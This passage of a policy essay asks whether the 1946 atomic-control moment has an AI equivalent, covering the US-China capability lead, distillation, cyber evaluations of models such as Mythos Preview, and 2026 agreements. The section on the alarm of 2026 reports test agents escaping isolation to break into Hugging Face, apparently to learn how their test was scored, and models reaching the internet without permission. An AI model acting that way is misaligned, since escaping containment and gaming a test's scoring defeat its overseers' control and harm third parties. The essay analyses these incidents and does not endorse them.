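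He proposes an assembly with a fixed deadline, modelled on the convention that wrote the US Constitution in 1787. Powerful states would have more say in it and a larger share of the benefits. He does not discuss the veto in his introduction, but his example suggests how an assembly might avoid one. Under the earlier American constitution, any of the thirteen states could block an amendment, but the new one took effect once nine had ratified it.

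This removes the veto over the text, but a country can still refuse to join. The Soviet Union did so after the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which had no veto, adopted the American plan. In 1787 the larger states could go ahead without Rhode Island, which held out until 1790. An AI agreement without China or the United States would lack one of the two countries it most needed. Guerreschi also cites the Swiss federation as a model, but the Swiss adopted their 1848 constitution after one side won a civil war.

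### What American and Chinese experts proposed in 2026

Experts involved in talks between the United States and China have asked for much less. A September 2026 Straits Times report, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, describes recommendations by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. The recommendations appear to come from Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, which gives an American and a Chinese perspective on acceptable uses of AI in national security.

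Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Jiang wants a rule that AI may never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons, and an agreed definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments do not use the phrase for different policies. He also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, in case one side's automated defences look like an attack to the other. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has doubts about hotlines, because Chinese officials would not take American calls about the "spy balloon" of February 2023.

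The nuclear precedent for these proposals is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. They would reduce the chance of accidental war but would not limit chips, training or the power of anyone's models. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, makes similarly modest suggestions, including emergency contact points and voluntary lists of unacceptable cyber activities. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, explicitly oppose an arms-control-style deal and would exclude American export controls from the talks. Since those controls cover advanced chips, the talks would leave out the hardware on which the MIRI draft depends.

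### Where AI differs from atomic energy

Zaidi and Dafoe warn against copying the 1946 plans directly. One difference they list is that private companies develop AI, whereas the US government owned the whole atomic industry in 1946. Washington could have offered Oak Ridge to an international body without asking shareholders. If it took over chips today, the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution would require it to pay for them. The MIRI draft mostly avoids this problem by leaving large data centres with their owners.

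AI also has far wider economic uses than atomic energy. Atomic power was only a hope in 1946, so nobody would have lost a business built on it. A halt on AI would deprive investors and customers of something they already have or expect soon, even if existing models kept running.

Zaidi and Dafoe also expect verification to be harder for AI. One reason is that a trained model is a file, and anyone who obtains it can copy it. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the MIRI draft's upper threshold, and many of them were free to download. The draft can limit further training of those models but cannot recall them. MIRI's researchers conclude that a halt has to come before anyone trains a dangerous model, which is a problem for plans that wait for a first demonstration. After Hiroshima, other countries still had to build their own plants, but a thief could take a dangerous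 model that was ready to use.

The last difference is that AI's strategic value has no obvious ceiling. Once a country can destroy its rival's cities, each additional bomb adds less, so the country can accept a limit without losing much. If each improvement in AI brings a further military or economic advantage, a government may never feel that it has enough. Fear of losing control of the AI could persuade governments to accept a limit, but only those that share the fear.

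The 2025 review of the nuclear analogy found that researchers mainly use it to draw warnings and bold ideas from 1946, which they can do even if chips do not behave like uranium. The MIRI draft depends more heavily on the similarity. Its case is strongest for large data centres, which are expensive and few, and much weaker for ideas and finished models.

### What might play the part of denaturing

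Denaturing was supposed to let countries use atomic fuel without being able to make bombs from it. The closest equivalent for AI is to connect chips with slow cables. With the methods of 2025, training a model requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished one does. A data centre with slow connections could therefore run models for customers but could not easily train a large one.

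Like denaturing, this safeguard could fail as methods improve. New bomb designs overcame the impurities in spoiled plutonium, and new training methods might work over slow connections, which is one reason the MIRI draft bans research on such methods. An owner who expelled the inspectors could also fit faster cables, a much smaller job than building an isotope separation plant.

Another candidate is a device on the chip that would report or block forbidden uses. MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that one able to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop, and say that owners could probably bypass present versions. They want inspectors on site until the technology matures. That is more careful than the public reception of denaturing in 1946, but the temptation to trust a technical fix too soon would be similarly strong, because the device would spare both governments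 the foreign inspectors they dislike.

The assumption that running a model is safe and only training is dangerous could fail even if the cables and chips worked perfectly. The draft allows existing models to run because, as of August 2025, they did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. MIRI's researchers say that once a model can do a substantial share of AI research, controls would have to cover its use too. Inspectors would then have to know what the model was working on, which is far more intrusive than checking that nobody is training a new one.

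## Does AI offer a comparable moment of unilateral advantage?

On the evidence of 2026, no company or country has a lead in AI that resembles the American atomic monopoly, which lasted 49 months. The best models overtake one another within weeks, and most estimates put Chinese developers four to nine months behind American ones. The best reason to expect a bigger lead in future is that AI may speed up AI research. That could greatly widen the gap in ability between the leader and its rivals, but it would not by itself give anyone more time to negotiate.

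Writers who borrow the plot of 1946 need a leader that can trade its advantage for rules that bind everyone. For that to happen, five things have to be true:

1. One actor gets far ahead of all the others.
2. The lead lasts long enough for an agreement.
3. The lead gives its holder power over its rivals.
4. A government can direct it.
5. The holder offers control instead of keeping the advantage.

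In 1946 the United States was far ahead in atomic weapons and stayed ahead for four years, and its government owned the plants. But the lead gave it little power over the Soviet Union, and its officials disagreed about giving up that lead. If each of the five conditions had a 70 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be about 17 percent. They are not independent, because a longer lead allows more time for talks but also gives the holder more reason to keep it.

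### How far ahead the leaders are

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year from March 2023, and no later model has stayed on top nearly as long. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model held it for about seven weeks. The American atomic monopoly lasted about thirty times as long as that median. The short leads partly reflect how often companies release new models, and the top model may be ahead by only a point or two. Still, none of these companies was far ahead of the rest for long.

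For a treaty between states, the gap between countries matters more. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In April 2026 the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

Then in July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which ranked above a model that had been Anthropic's flagship until June and cost 40 percent less. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, went further and wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

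By late November the estimates had swung back toward a wider gap. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that the gap might grow to nine months because the United States had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad and to copy American models. On another index of general ability, the best public American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47, though a recent change of method had pushed Chinese models down slightly. Estimates that change this much within eight months depend heavily on which company last released a model.

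Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained model. The lag of open-weight models therefore shows roughly how long an ability stays in the hands of a few companies. Epoch AI measured this lag at four months on average in the first part of 2026. It also put the gap at 8 points on its index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out roughly eight months apart. Both figures can be right because progress is uneven, so a lag in months is a poor guide to a lag in ability.

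Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyberattack skills by counting the months between each open-weight model's release and that of the closed model it matched. It tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, on 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated attacks on whole networks. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks, and a closed model from almost seven months earlier on the simulated attacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them, and thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its setup for them.

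An October analysis listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in cyber skills. Because the two organisations used different tests, the results do not show whether the gap has grown again.

| Comparison | Source | When | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, general ability | Epoch AI | 2023–2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
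| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, general ability | CAISI | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, general ability | Epoch AI | Early 2026 | 4 months on average |
| GLM-5.2 and closed models, cyber | AISI | June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Chinese and Western models, general ability | Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | Possibly up to 9 months |

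### Why American leads shrink

The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, estimates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports the Institute's view that, based on how ability has grown with compute in the past, this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. The measured lead is about half as long, and the Institute attributes the missing six and a half months to distillation.

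Distillation means sending prompts to one model and training another on its answers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) points out that developers often do this legitimately, for instance to make smaller versions of their own models. American companies object when rivals distill their models without permission. ChinaTalk mentions one campaign by the Chinese firm Alibaba involving 151 million exchanges. Tom's Hardware notes that several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress.

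ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after cyclists who save effort by riding close behind another rider. A company a few months behind can buy training data more cheaply once it is no longer new, read about methods that others have proved, or hire people who know them. Spies can steal a finished model. Epoch AI adds that a breakthrough may help rivals by showing that something is possible, so they put their effort into reproducing it. The use of the atomic bomb in August 1945 showed other countries that it could be built, but an AI company that already has chips can act on such knowledge much sooner than they could.

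Going by the Institute's figures, more chips also seem unlikely to give the United States a long lead. The theoretical American lead of 13 months corresponds to 16 times the compute, or four doublings. If each doubling adds the same amount of time, it adds a little over three months, so doubling the compute advantage again, to 32 times, would extend the lead to about 16 months.

Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing loopholes in export controls and stopping distillation. The lower end fits the Institute's estimate of a 13-month lead without distillation, but the upper end would require more than stopping distillation. Even a 24-month lead would be less than half as long as the atomic monopoly.

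Companies have begun to limit what rivals can learn from their models' outputs. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that hiding its models' full reasoning and flagging suspicious users has cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around these measures. Rivals can still learn from the software a model writes, because users see the code and can test whether it works.

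A company can lengthen its lead further by not releasing its best model. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their strongest models internal for a while. But other governments have no new reason to negotiate if they do not know what a secret model can do, and once the leader shows them, companies in their countries know what to aim for.

### Claude Mythos Preview

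The nearest real case is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic withheld from wide release in April 2026. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic instead started an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure the world's most important software.

AISI tested Mythos Preview on a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". An attacker has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. It also solved 73 percent of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks. No model could do any of these tasks before April 2025.

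Anthropic's lead over other American companies lasted less than a month. On 30 April AISI published its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which finished the same network attack in 2 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the difference between two successes and Mythos' three means very little. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. The software developer Simon Willison noted that day that GPT-5.5 was already generally available, while Mythos was not (Willison (2026)). Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos could not keep similar hacking ability from the public.

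China took longer and has only partly caught up. In July, Kimi K3 finished "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts, about three and a half months after Mythos Preview first did it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) still rated it significantly below the leading American models. It completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for those models. The testers also gave it 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 never used one to take full control of the program, while the best models did so with 20 of the 41 on average.

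In August the Chinese company Z.ai announced that its GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent at finding flaws, against 83.8 for Anthropic's newer Mythos 5. It trailed by 54.4 to 78.0 at turning flaws into working attacks, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. If these self-reported scores are roughly right, Chinese developers reached the American level at finding flaws within about four months but remained well behind at exploiting them.

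The United States government responded with two measures, which the campaigner Andrea Miotti describes in Persuasion. An executive order set up voluntary government reviews of AI models before release. When Anthropic later released Fable 5, a scaled-back version of Mythos, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic had to disable both. By November, a successor, Fable 5.2, was the highest-scoring public model. The government treated the models as assets to keep from foreigners, and neither measure offered other governments anything in return for accepting limits of their own.

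### If AI speeds up AI research

A small lead could still become a very large one. Suppose the leading company builds a model that makes its research run *s* times faster, and a rival is four months behind. Progress here is measured in "ordinary months", each being what a developer would achieve in a month without such a model.

The rival needs four months to build the same model. During those four months the leader makes 4 × *s* ordinary months of progress. If its research runs twice as fast, the gap when the rival arrives is 8 ordinary months, and if it runs five times as fast, the gap is 20. The same calculation with a longer initial lead gives bigger numbers:

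| Initial lead | Research twice as fast | Research five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (average open-weight lag in early 2026) | 8 ordinary months | 20 ordinary months |
| 7 months (average Chinese lag, 2023–2025) | 14 ordinary months | 35 ordinary months |
| 13 months (estimated American lead without distillation) | 26 ordinary months | 65 ordinary months |

Twenty ordinary months would be a serious gap. In about a year, AISI's expert hacking tasks went from impossible for every model to 73 percent solved. A country whose opponent was 20 months ahead might have defences built for an earlier generation of attacks.

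But the leader does not get 20 months to negotiate, because the rival's research also speeds up once it has built the same model. If both then work at the same speed, the rival reaches each later level four months after the leader did, whatever the value of *s*, even though the gap in ability has grown.

The lag does grow if the rival gets less benefit from the same model, which is plausible for a country with a sixteenth of the compute. Suppose the leader works five times as fast as before, and the rival reaches the leader's starting point in month four but then works only twice as fast as before. By month ten the leader has made 50 ordinary months of progress and the rival 12. The leader passed the 12-month mark after 2.4 months, so the rival is now 7.6 months behind instead of four. Because its lead grows every month, the leader has a strong reason to wait before making an offer, and the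 rival has a reason to interfere before the gap grows further.

The postwar talks took far longer than four months. Ten months passed between Hiroshima and Baruch's speech, and another six before the vote, which produced no agreement. Four months after Hiroshima, the foreign ministers had not yet met in Moscow to discuss setting up a commission. Negotiators with a ready-made draft could move faster, but they would still have to agree on inspections, which took years in later arms control talks.

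The calculation also assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader in those four months. If the leader sells access to the faster model, or if someone steals it, the gap will be smaller. *s* also measures the speed of research as a whole, so a model that writes software ten times as fast as a person does not make research ten times as fast if each experiment still occupies the same chips for the same number of weeks.

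### Evidence on research speed

AI progress has already sped up once. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew about 90 percent faster from April 2024 than in the two years before. Growth in the length of tasks that models can complete, a separate measure, sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. Epoch links the change to new reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and to the training method behind them. It does not attribute the change to AI doing research. Despite the faster pace, Chinese developers' models stayed within 14 months of the frontier throughout.

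Progress in cyber skills may have sped up more recently. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI said it was unclear whether they marked a new and faster one. The change from 8 months to 4.7 is a speed-up of about 1.7 times in a single skill. These estimates measure what the models can do, so they don't show how much of the gain came from AI helping to build them.

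The most direct evidence on *s* comes from Anthropic, which reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling in its own pace. This is one developer's account of itself, and it does not rule out a large speed-up later, but it suggests that *s* is currently below 2 at a company that uses AI heavily in its work. A lead of four to seven months would then equal less than 8 to 14 months of progress at the ordinary pace.

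The case for a sudden, decisive lead depends on a future change in research speed, and nobody can predict from the present trend when that change will come. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies to build smarter-than-human systems within one to ten years. On that forecast, *s* could reach 5 before the next American election or not at all this decade.

### What power a lead would give

A lead in AI might be more useful than the bomb was, because its holder could use it without killing anyone. Miotti quotes General Joshua Rudd, head of the National Security Agency, as confirming that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. If so, a government that had such a model for six months could learn a great deal about its rivals, including where they keep their data centres, whereas American planners in the late 1940s could not find the Soviet plants.

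The quotation does not specify how the test worked or what access the model had at the start. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders watching for an intruder, so success there does not show that a model could break into a well-guarded system. Sceptics cited by Epoch AI also note that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on many tests and that its release did not lead to a cyber catastrophe.

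Spying on a rival is also much easier than making it accept inspectors. Hiroshima showed what the bomb could do without making the next one less effective. A cyberattack often uses a flaw that the victim can repair once it knows about it, so demonstrating the ability to attack can weaken it. To force China to sign a treaty, the United States would have to threaten something worse than a cyberattack, and China has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence could disable even those. That would take an AI far beyond any that exists, and Chinese leaders would have to believe it could do this before it had been used.

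Frontier ability may not matter most. JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting that the best models will bring an unassailable strategic advantage, and China as betting on spreading AI widely through its economy, especially through machines and manufacturing. If China's theory is closer to the truth, a lead of some months at the frontier would give Washington little to bargain with, even if everyone agreed that the lead existed.

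### Who would make the offer

Unlike the atomic plants of 1946, the technology behind an AI lead would belong to a private company, at least at first. The AI Futures Project warns that a tiny group of people, or a single person, might win the race and control the world's only superintelligent AIs "for some months". A foreign government would not know whether to bargain with the president or the company's chief executive.

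The Mythos case suggests that Washington can stop a company from supplying a model, a weaker power than directing what the company builds. The executive order made reviews voluntary. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations for AI-driven cyberattacks. A government could take firmer control in an emergency, as the United States did with atomic research during the war. But the Manhattan Project took three years to produce a bomb, and a government that began organising after the first demonstration might use up a four-month lead before it gained any control.

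American policy has also favoured keeping the lead. The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race", and David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, argued that with China six to nine months behind, "every month counts". 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* cites both to show why people think the United States cannot risk slowing down. Anthropic, which warns about the dangers of AI more than most companies do, also wants the American lead to grow. The AI Futures Project does not expect the winner of the race to reduce the risk by slowing down unilaterally.

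A ChinaTalk article disputes the fear behind these positions. It estimates that China is six or seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if its companies could not follow American ones, so American restraint would slow them too. If distillation and similar methods save China six months, and American companies hold each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers have nothing new to copy during that time, and the balance may barely change. The article concludes that the United States could regulate its own companies without necessarily needing an agreement with China.

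That would be good for AI safety, but it weakens the argument from unilateral advantage. A leader that can slow down safely by itself doesn't need to trade its lead for a treaty, and one that can't, because a rival is close behind, has little to trade. A leader that offered international control anyway would need another motive, such as Kokotajlo's fear that AI would turn against its owner.

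## Does AI offer a comparable moment of shared alarm?

AI frightened many people in 2026, including some who build it, and the United States and China began to talk about its risks. By the end of November they had agreed to hold a dialogue and to warn each other of serious incidents, and had reached an unwritten understanding that humans should take part in major military decisions. But neither government accepted a limit on how capable its AI may become, and American officials still said that their country had to stay ahead.

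### What alarm did in 1945 and 1946

Days after the bombing of Hiroshima, Freda Kirchwey, editor of the American magazine *The Nation*, wrote in an editorial titled "One World or None" that humanity would sooner or later destroy itself unless an international body with real power took charge of the bomb. According to The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New*, a 1946 book with the same title, with essays by Albert Einstein, Robert Oppenheimer and Walter Lippmann, became a bestseller and then a frightening short film.

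Fear of the bomb was only one reason such ideas were taken seriously. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that a war most people saw as a catastrophe had just ended, and that the world had seen the bomb destroy two cities. By the end of 1945 scientists had formed groups to campaign for control. Governments were also setting up the United Nations, so an atomic authority would have been one new institution among several. In 2026 scientists are worried about AI, but there has been no recent world war and AI has not destroyed a city.

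The same bombing also drove the arms race. Stalin ordered his crash programme that month, and Britain restarted the project it had paused during the war. When another country has a weapon, a government has reason to want its own as well as to want a ban.

### When alarm favours an agreement

Whether an alarm pushes two rival governments towards common limits depends on three questions:

- Do both governments see the danger?
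- Do they fear the technology more than they fear each other?
- Does the remedy need the other side?

Stalin seems not to have shared the alarm of 1946 about an arms race, and Washington soon worried more about the Soviet Union than about the bomb. But controlling the bomb did require Soviet cooperation, because American law could not stop the Soviet Union from building one.

How much fear it takes for a government to prefer a joint halt to a race depends on how confident it is of winning. Suppose it values winning at 100, losing at −100, and a joint halt at 0. If it gives itself a 70 percent chance of winning, the race is worth 40 on average (70 minus 30). Now add a probability *q* that the race ends in a disaster for everyone, which the government considers as bad as losing. The race is then worth 40 × (1 − *q*) − 100 × *q*, which is below zero once *q* is above about 29 percent. The table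 gives the risk of disaster above which a halt is the better choice.

| Chance of winning, as the government sees it | If disaster is as bad as losing | If disaster is ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Any risk at all | Any risk at all |
| 70% | 29% | 4% |
| 90% | 44% | 7% |

The numbers are only illustrative and depend on the assumption that both sides would keep to the halt. A government that expects to lose prefers a halt even if it thinks the technology is safe. A leader confident of winning would prefer one only if it were quite frightened of the technology, so agreement is hardest when both sides expect to win.

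A government frightened by its own companies' AI can regulate those companies. It needs a foreign government's help only if the danger crosses borders, or if it believes that restraint at home would let a rival win.

### The alarm of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models shared by developers. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored. The break-in is the closest event so far to a first demonstration of AI that its makers failed to control.

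OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that advanced models had left their test environments and reached the internet without permission, according to the *Foreign Affairs* analysis that Dnes.bg summarises. The disclosures worried officials in Washington.

By September people inside the industry were raising the alarm, including in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and an essay in which Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for AI development to slow down. The Associated Press reported that Amodei and Sam Altman briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. Six days later Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and covers how American companies supervise themselves, so China has no commitments under it.

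The warnings continued into the autumn. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy* and now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay about the risk that people will lose control of AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari shared the essay and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

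President Trump was much less worried. His government had rejected global governance of AI in February. At the November summit of APEC, a group of Pacific economies, in Shenzhen, China, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and called the technology "almost completely good", though with some bad elements that needed watching. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that after the summit Trump said he was open to reasonable regulation as long as it did not destroy "trillions of dollars of value".

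### What Washington and Beijing agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in September alongside their trade talks, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). On 25 September, after Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other.

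The two governments described the dialogue slightly differently. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and promised the exchange "in November 2026". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, so the name does not mean that the two countries are negotiating over the systems that treaty writers want to ban.

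On 10 November, Scott Bessent, the American Treasury Secretary, who leads on relations with China, said he wanted it to prevent misunderstandings and expected the United States and China to share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods would be useful even without a treaty, because inspectors and regulators would need them later.

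Trump and Xi talked about AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, within the deadline for the next exchange. News reports of the summit do not mention a separate session of the dialogue, so the exchange may have been the presidents' own conversation. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks, and Trump called for cooperation. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism.

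The main result became public the next day, when Bessent said in a television interview that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should never carry out major military actions by itself. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks included this. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide on life and death") points out that the Chinese account called for AI to stay under human control but did not mention any limits on military systems.

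An understanding like this is hard to verify. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They have not said which operations count as major. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. In November 2024, Xi agreed with President Joe Biden that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent's account is accurate, the 2026 understanding extends that principle to other military operations but is no easier to verify.

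The two presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Fear of AI and fear of the rival

On CNBC, Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" in AI, which may explain why it was easy to reach. Either country can promise to keep humans in charge of major operations without giving up any chips or models. A limit on training would require them to give some up, and Bessent said in the same interview that the United States had to stay ahead.

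Bessent also said that any AI attack people see comes from Chinese models, but the attack on Hugging Face came from an American company's agents. More importantly, he treats the danger as a reason to build faster, because he thinks the best defence against Chinese models is for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. If most officials think this way, further incidents could make them less willing to slow down.

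According to Frudd, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" and that the United States was leading by a lot. A president who believes both would prefer a joint halt over racing only if he saw a high risk of disaster.

Chip policy followed the same logic. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Export controls may well be good policy for a country that wants to keep its lead. But by tightening them when the two governments are supposed to be discussing a shared problem, Washington signals to Beijing that it sees China as the main threat.

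Xi has spoken more favorably of control in public. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that he called for shared rules and technical standards in Shanghai in July, and told Trump in September that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. It is hard to know how much fear motivates these statements, because China is behind in AI and would gain from limits anyway. Molotov's 1946 offer of international control was largely for publicity, but historians know this only because they can now read his cables.

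Roytburg (2026) mentions in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that China promotes open-source AI abroad. This is mild evidence that its government is not deeply alarmed, because a government that was very worried about losing control would probably be more careful about releases.

In some ways the two governments are better placed than their predecessors. Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021 that the great powers of the 1940s had more directly opposed interests than today's do, and knew less about each other. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, whereas Truman never met Stalin after the summer of 1945. So far the meetings have not reduced either side's fear of the other's progress.

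The remedy for the attack on Hugging Face mostly does not require China's cooperation. OpenAI can secure its own tests, and Congress can require it to. In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. China's consent becomes necessary if American politicians refuse to restrain their companies for fear of falling behind, as many do. That need is real but partly political, and it would shrink if these politicians accepted ChinaTalk's estimate that American restraint would slow Chinese developers too.

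### Does AI need its own Hiroshima?

The *Foreign Affairs* analysis argues that AI has not had a moment like the use of atomic bombs in 1945, when fear turned into political action. Politicians have to win public support for strict rules while the size of the threat is still abstract. The incidents of 2026 were remote from most people's lives and caused no mass harm, and the analysis says they are unlikely on their own to create the lasting political pressure needed to build and maintain a system of oversight.

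Events after July mostly support this view. The incidents led to warnings, briefings and a voluntary accord, and they may have helped bring about the dialogue with China. None of these obliged a company to stop anything. The Republicans lost ground in the midterm elections that autumn, but the president's position on AI regulation hardly changed.

The nature of the danger also makes alarm harder to sustain. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that anyone can understand how a bomb is dangerous, whereas the accident risks of AI can seem subtle, theoretical or fantastic. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* adds that much of the harm from AI would come after a company released a model, when other people used it maliciously. The public could then blame a criminal or a hostile government, and might pay little attention to the company or the technology.

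One reply is that alarm can build over several incidents. Public worry about years of radioactive fallout, and then the Cuban missile crisis, helped bring about the 1963 test ban, although nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. *AI 2040* relies on the same idea in its scenario, where several shocks precede the 2029 deal.

These cases are weaker support than they look, because people in 1962 already knew what an atomic bomb did to a city. Fallout and the Cuban crisis renewed a fear that Hiroshima had created. People have no comparable memory of an AI disaster, and they can also get used to small incidents. If every escape ends with an apology and a software fix, later escapes may get less attention.

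Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that fatal mistakes with military AI would happen repeatedly "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He wants governments to work out beforehand how AI errors could start or escalate a war.

The *Foreign Affairs* analysis concludes that waiting for a Hiroshima would be too dangerous. It also doubts that the nuclear order deserves its good reputation. It notes that the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan into abandoning weapons programmes, that other countries gave theirs up because of cost or a change of government, and that India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan built the bomb anyway. On this reading, even a shock as great as Hiroshima left a system that relied heavily on superpower pressure and luck, so a smaller shock would probably achieve less.

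### Would alarm lead to control or to a faster race?

Hiroshima showed that the bomb worked as its makers intended, so any government that saw it had reason to want one. If an AI escaped its makers' control, that would support Kokotajlo's view that such a technology endangers its owner. Rivals should then want the technology less, which is the main reason to hope that alarm about AI will lead to a better outcome than alarm about the bomb did.

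Shared alarm over an AI incident depends on people blaming the AI rather than its owner. A Chinese official who reads about the attack on Hugging Face may conclude that American companies are careless and that Chinese ones would manage better. American officials may think the same about an accident in China. In 1946 nobody could blame a chain reaction on a careless owner, but governments could still decide that the weapon was safe in their own hands.

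Much therefore depends on who causes the harm and who suffers it. The responses in the table are guesses based on each government's incentives, since none of these events has yet happened on a large scale.

| What causes the alarm | Whom the public blames | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| An American company's AI escapes and does great damage at home | The company | American regulation, with talks if Washington fears falling behind |
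| Chinese models take part in a major cyberattack on the United States | China | Tighter export controls and a faster race |
| Criminals use a freely available model to attack both countries | The criminals, and those who released the model | Joint limits on the spread of models |
| Automated defences nearly start a war between the two | Both governments' systems | Hotlines and rules on human control |

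Joint limits on who may have powerful models would resemble the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They would be easier to agree on than a halt, but they would not affect the race between the United States and China. China would also have to restrict the open models it now promotes.

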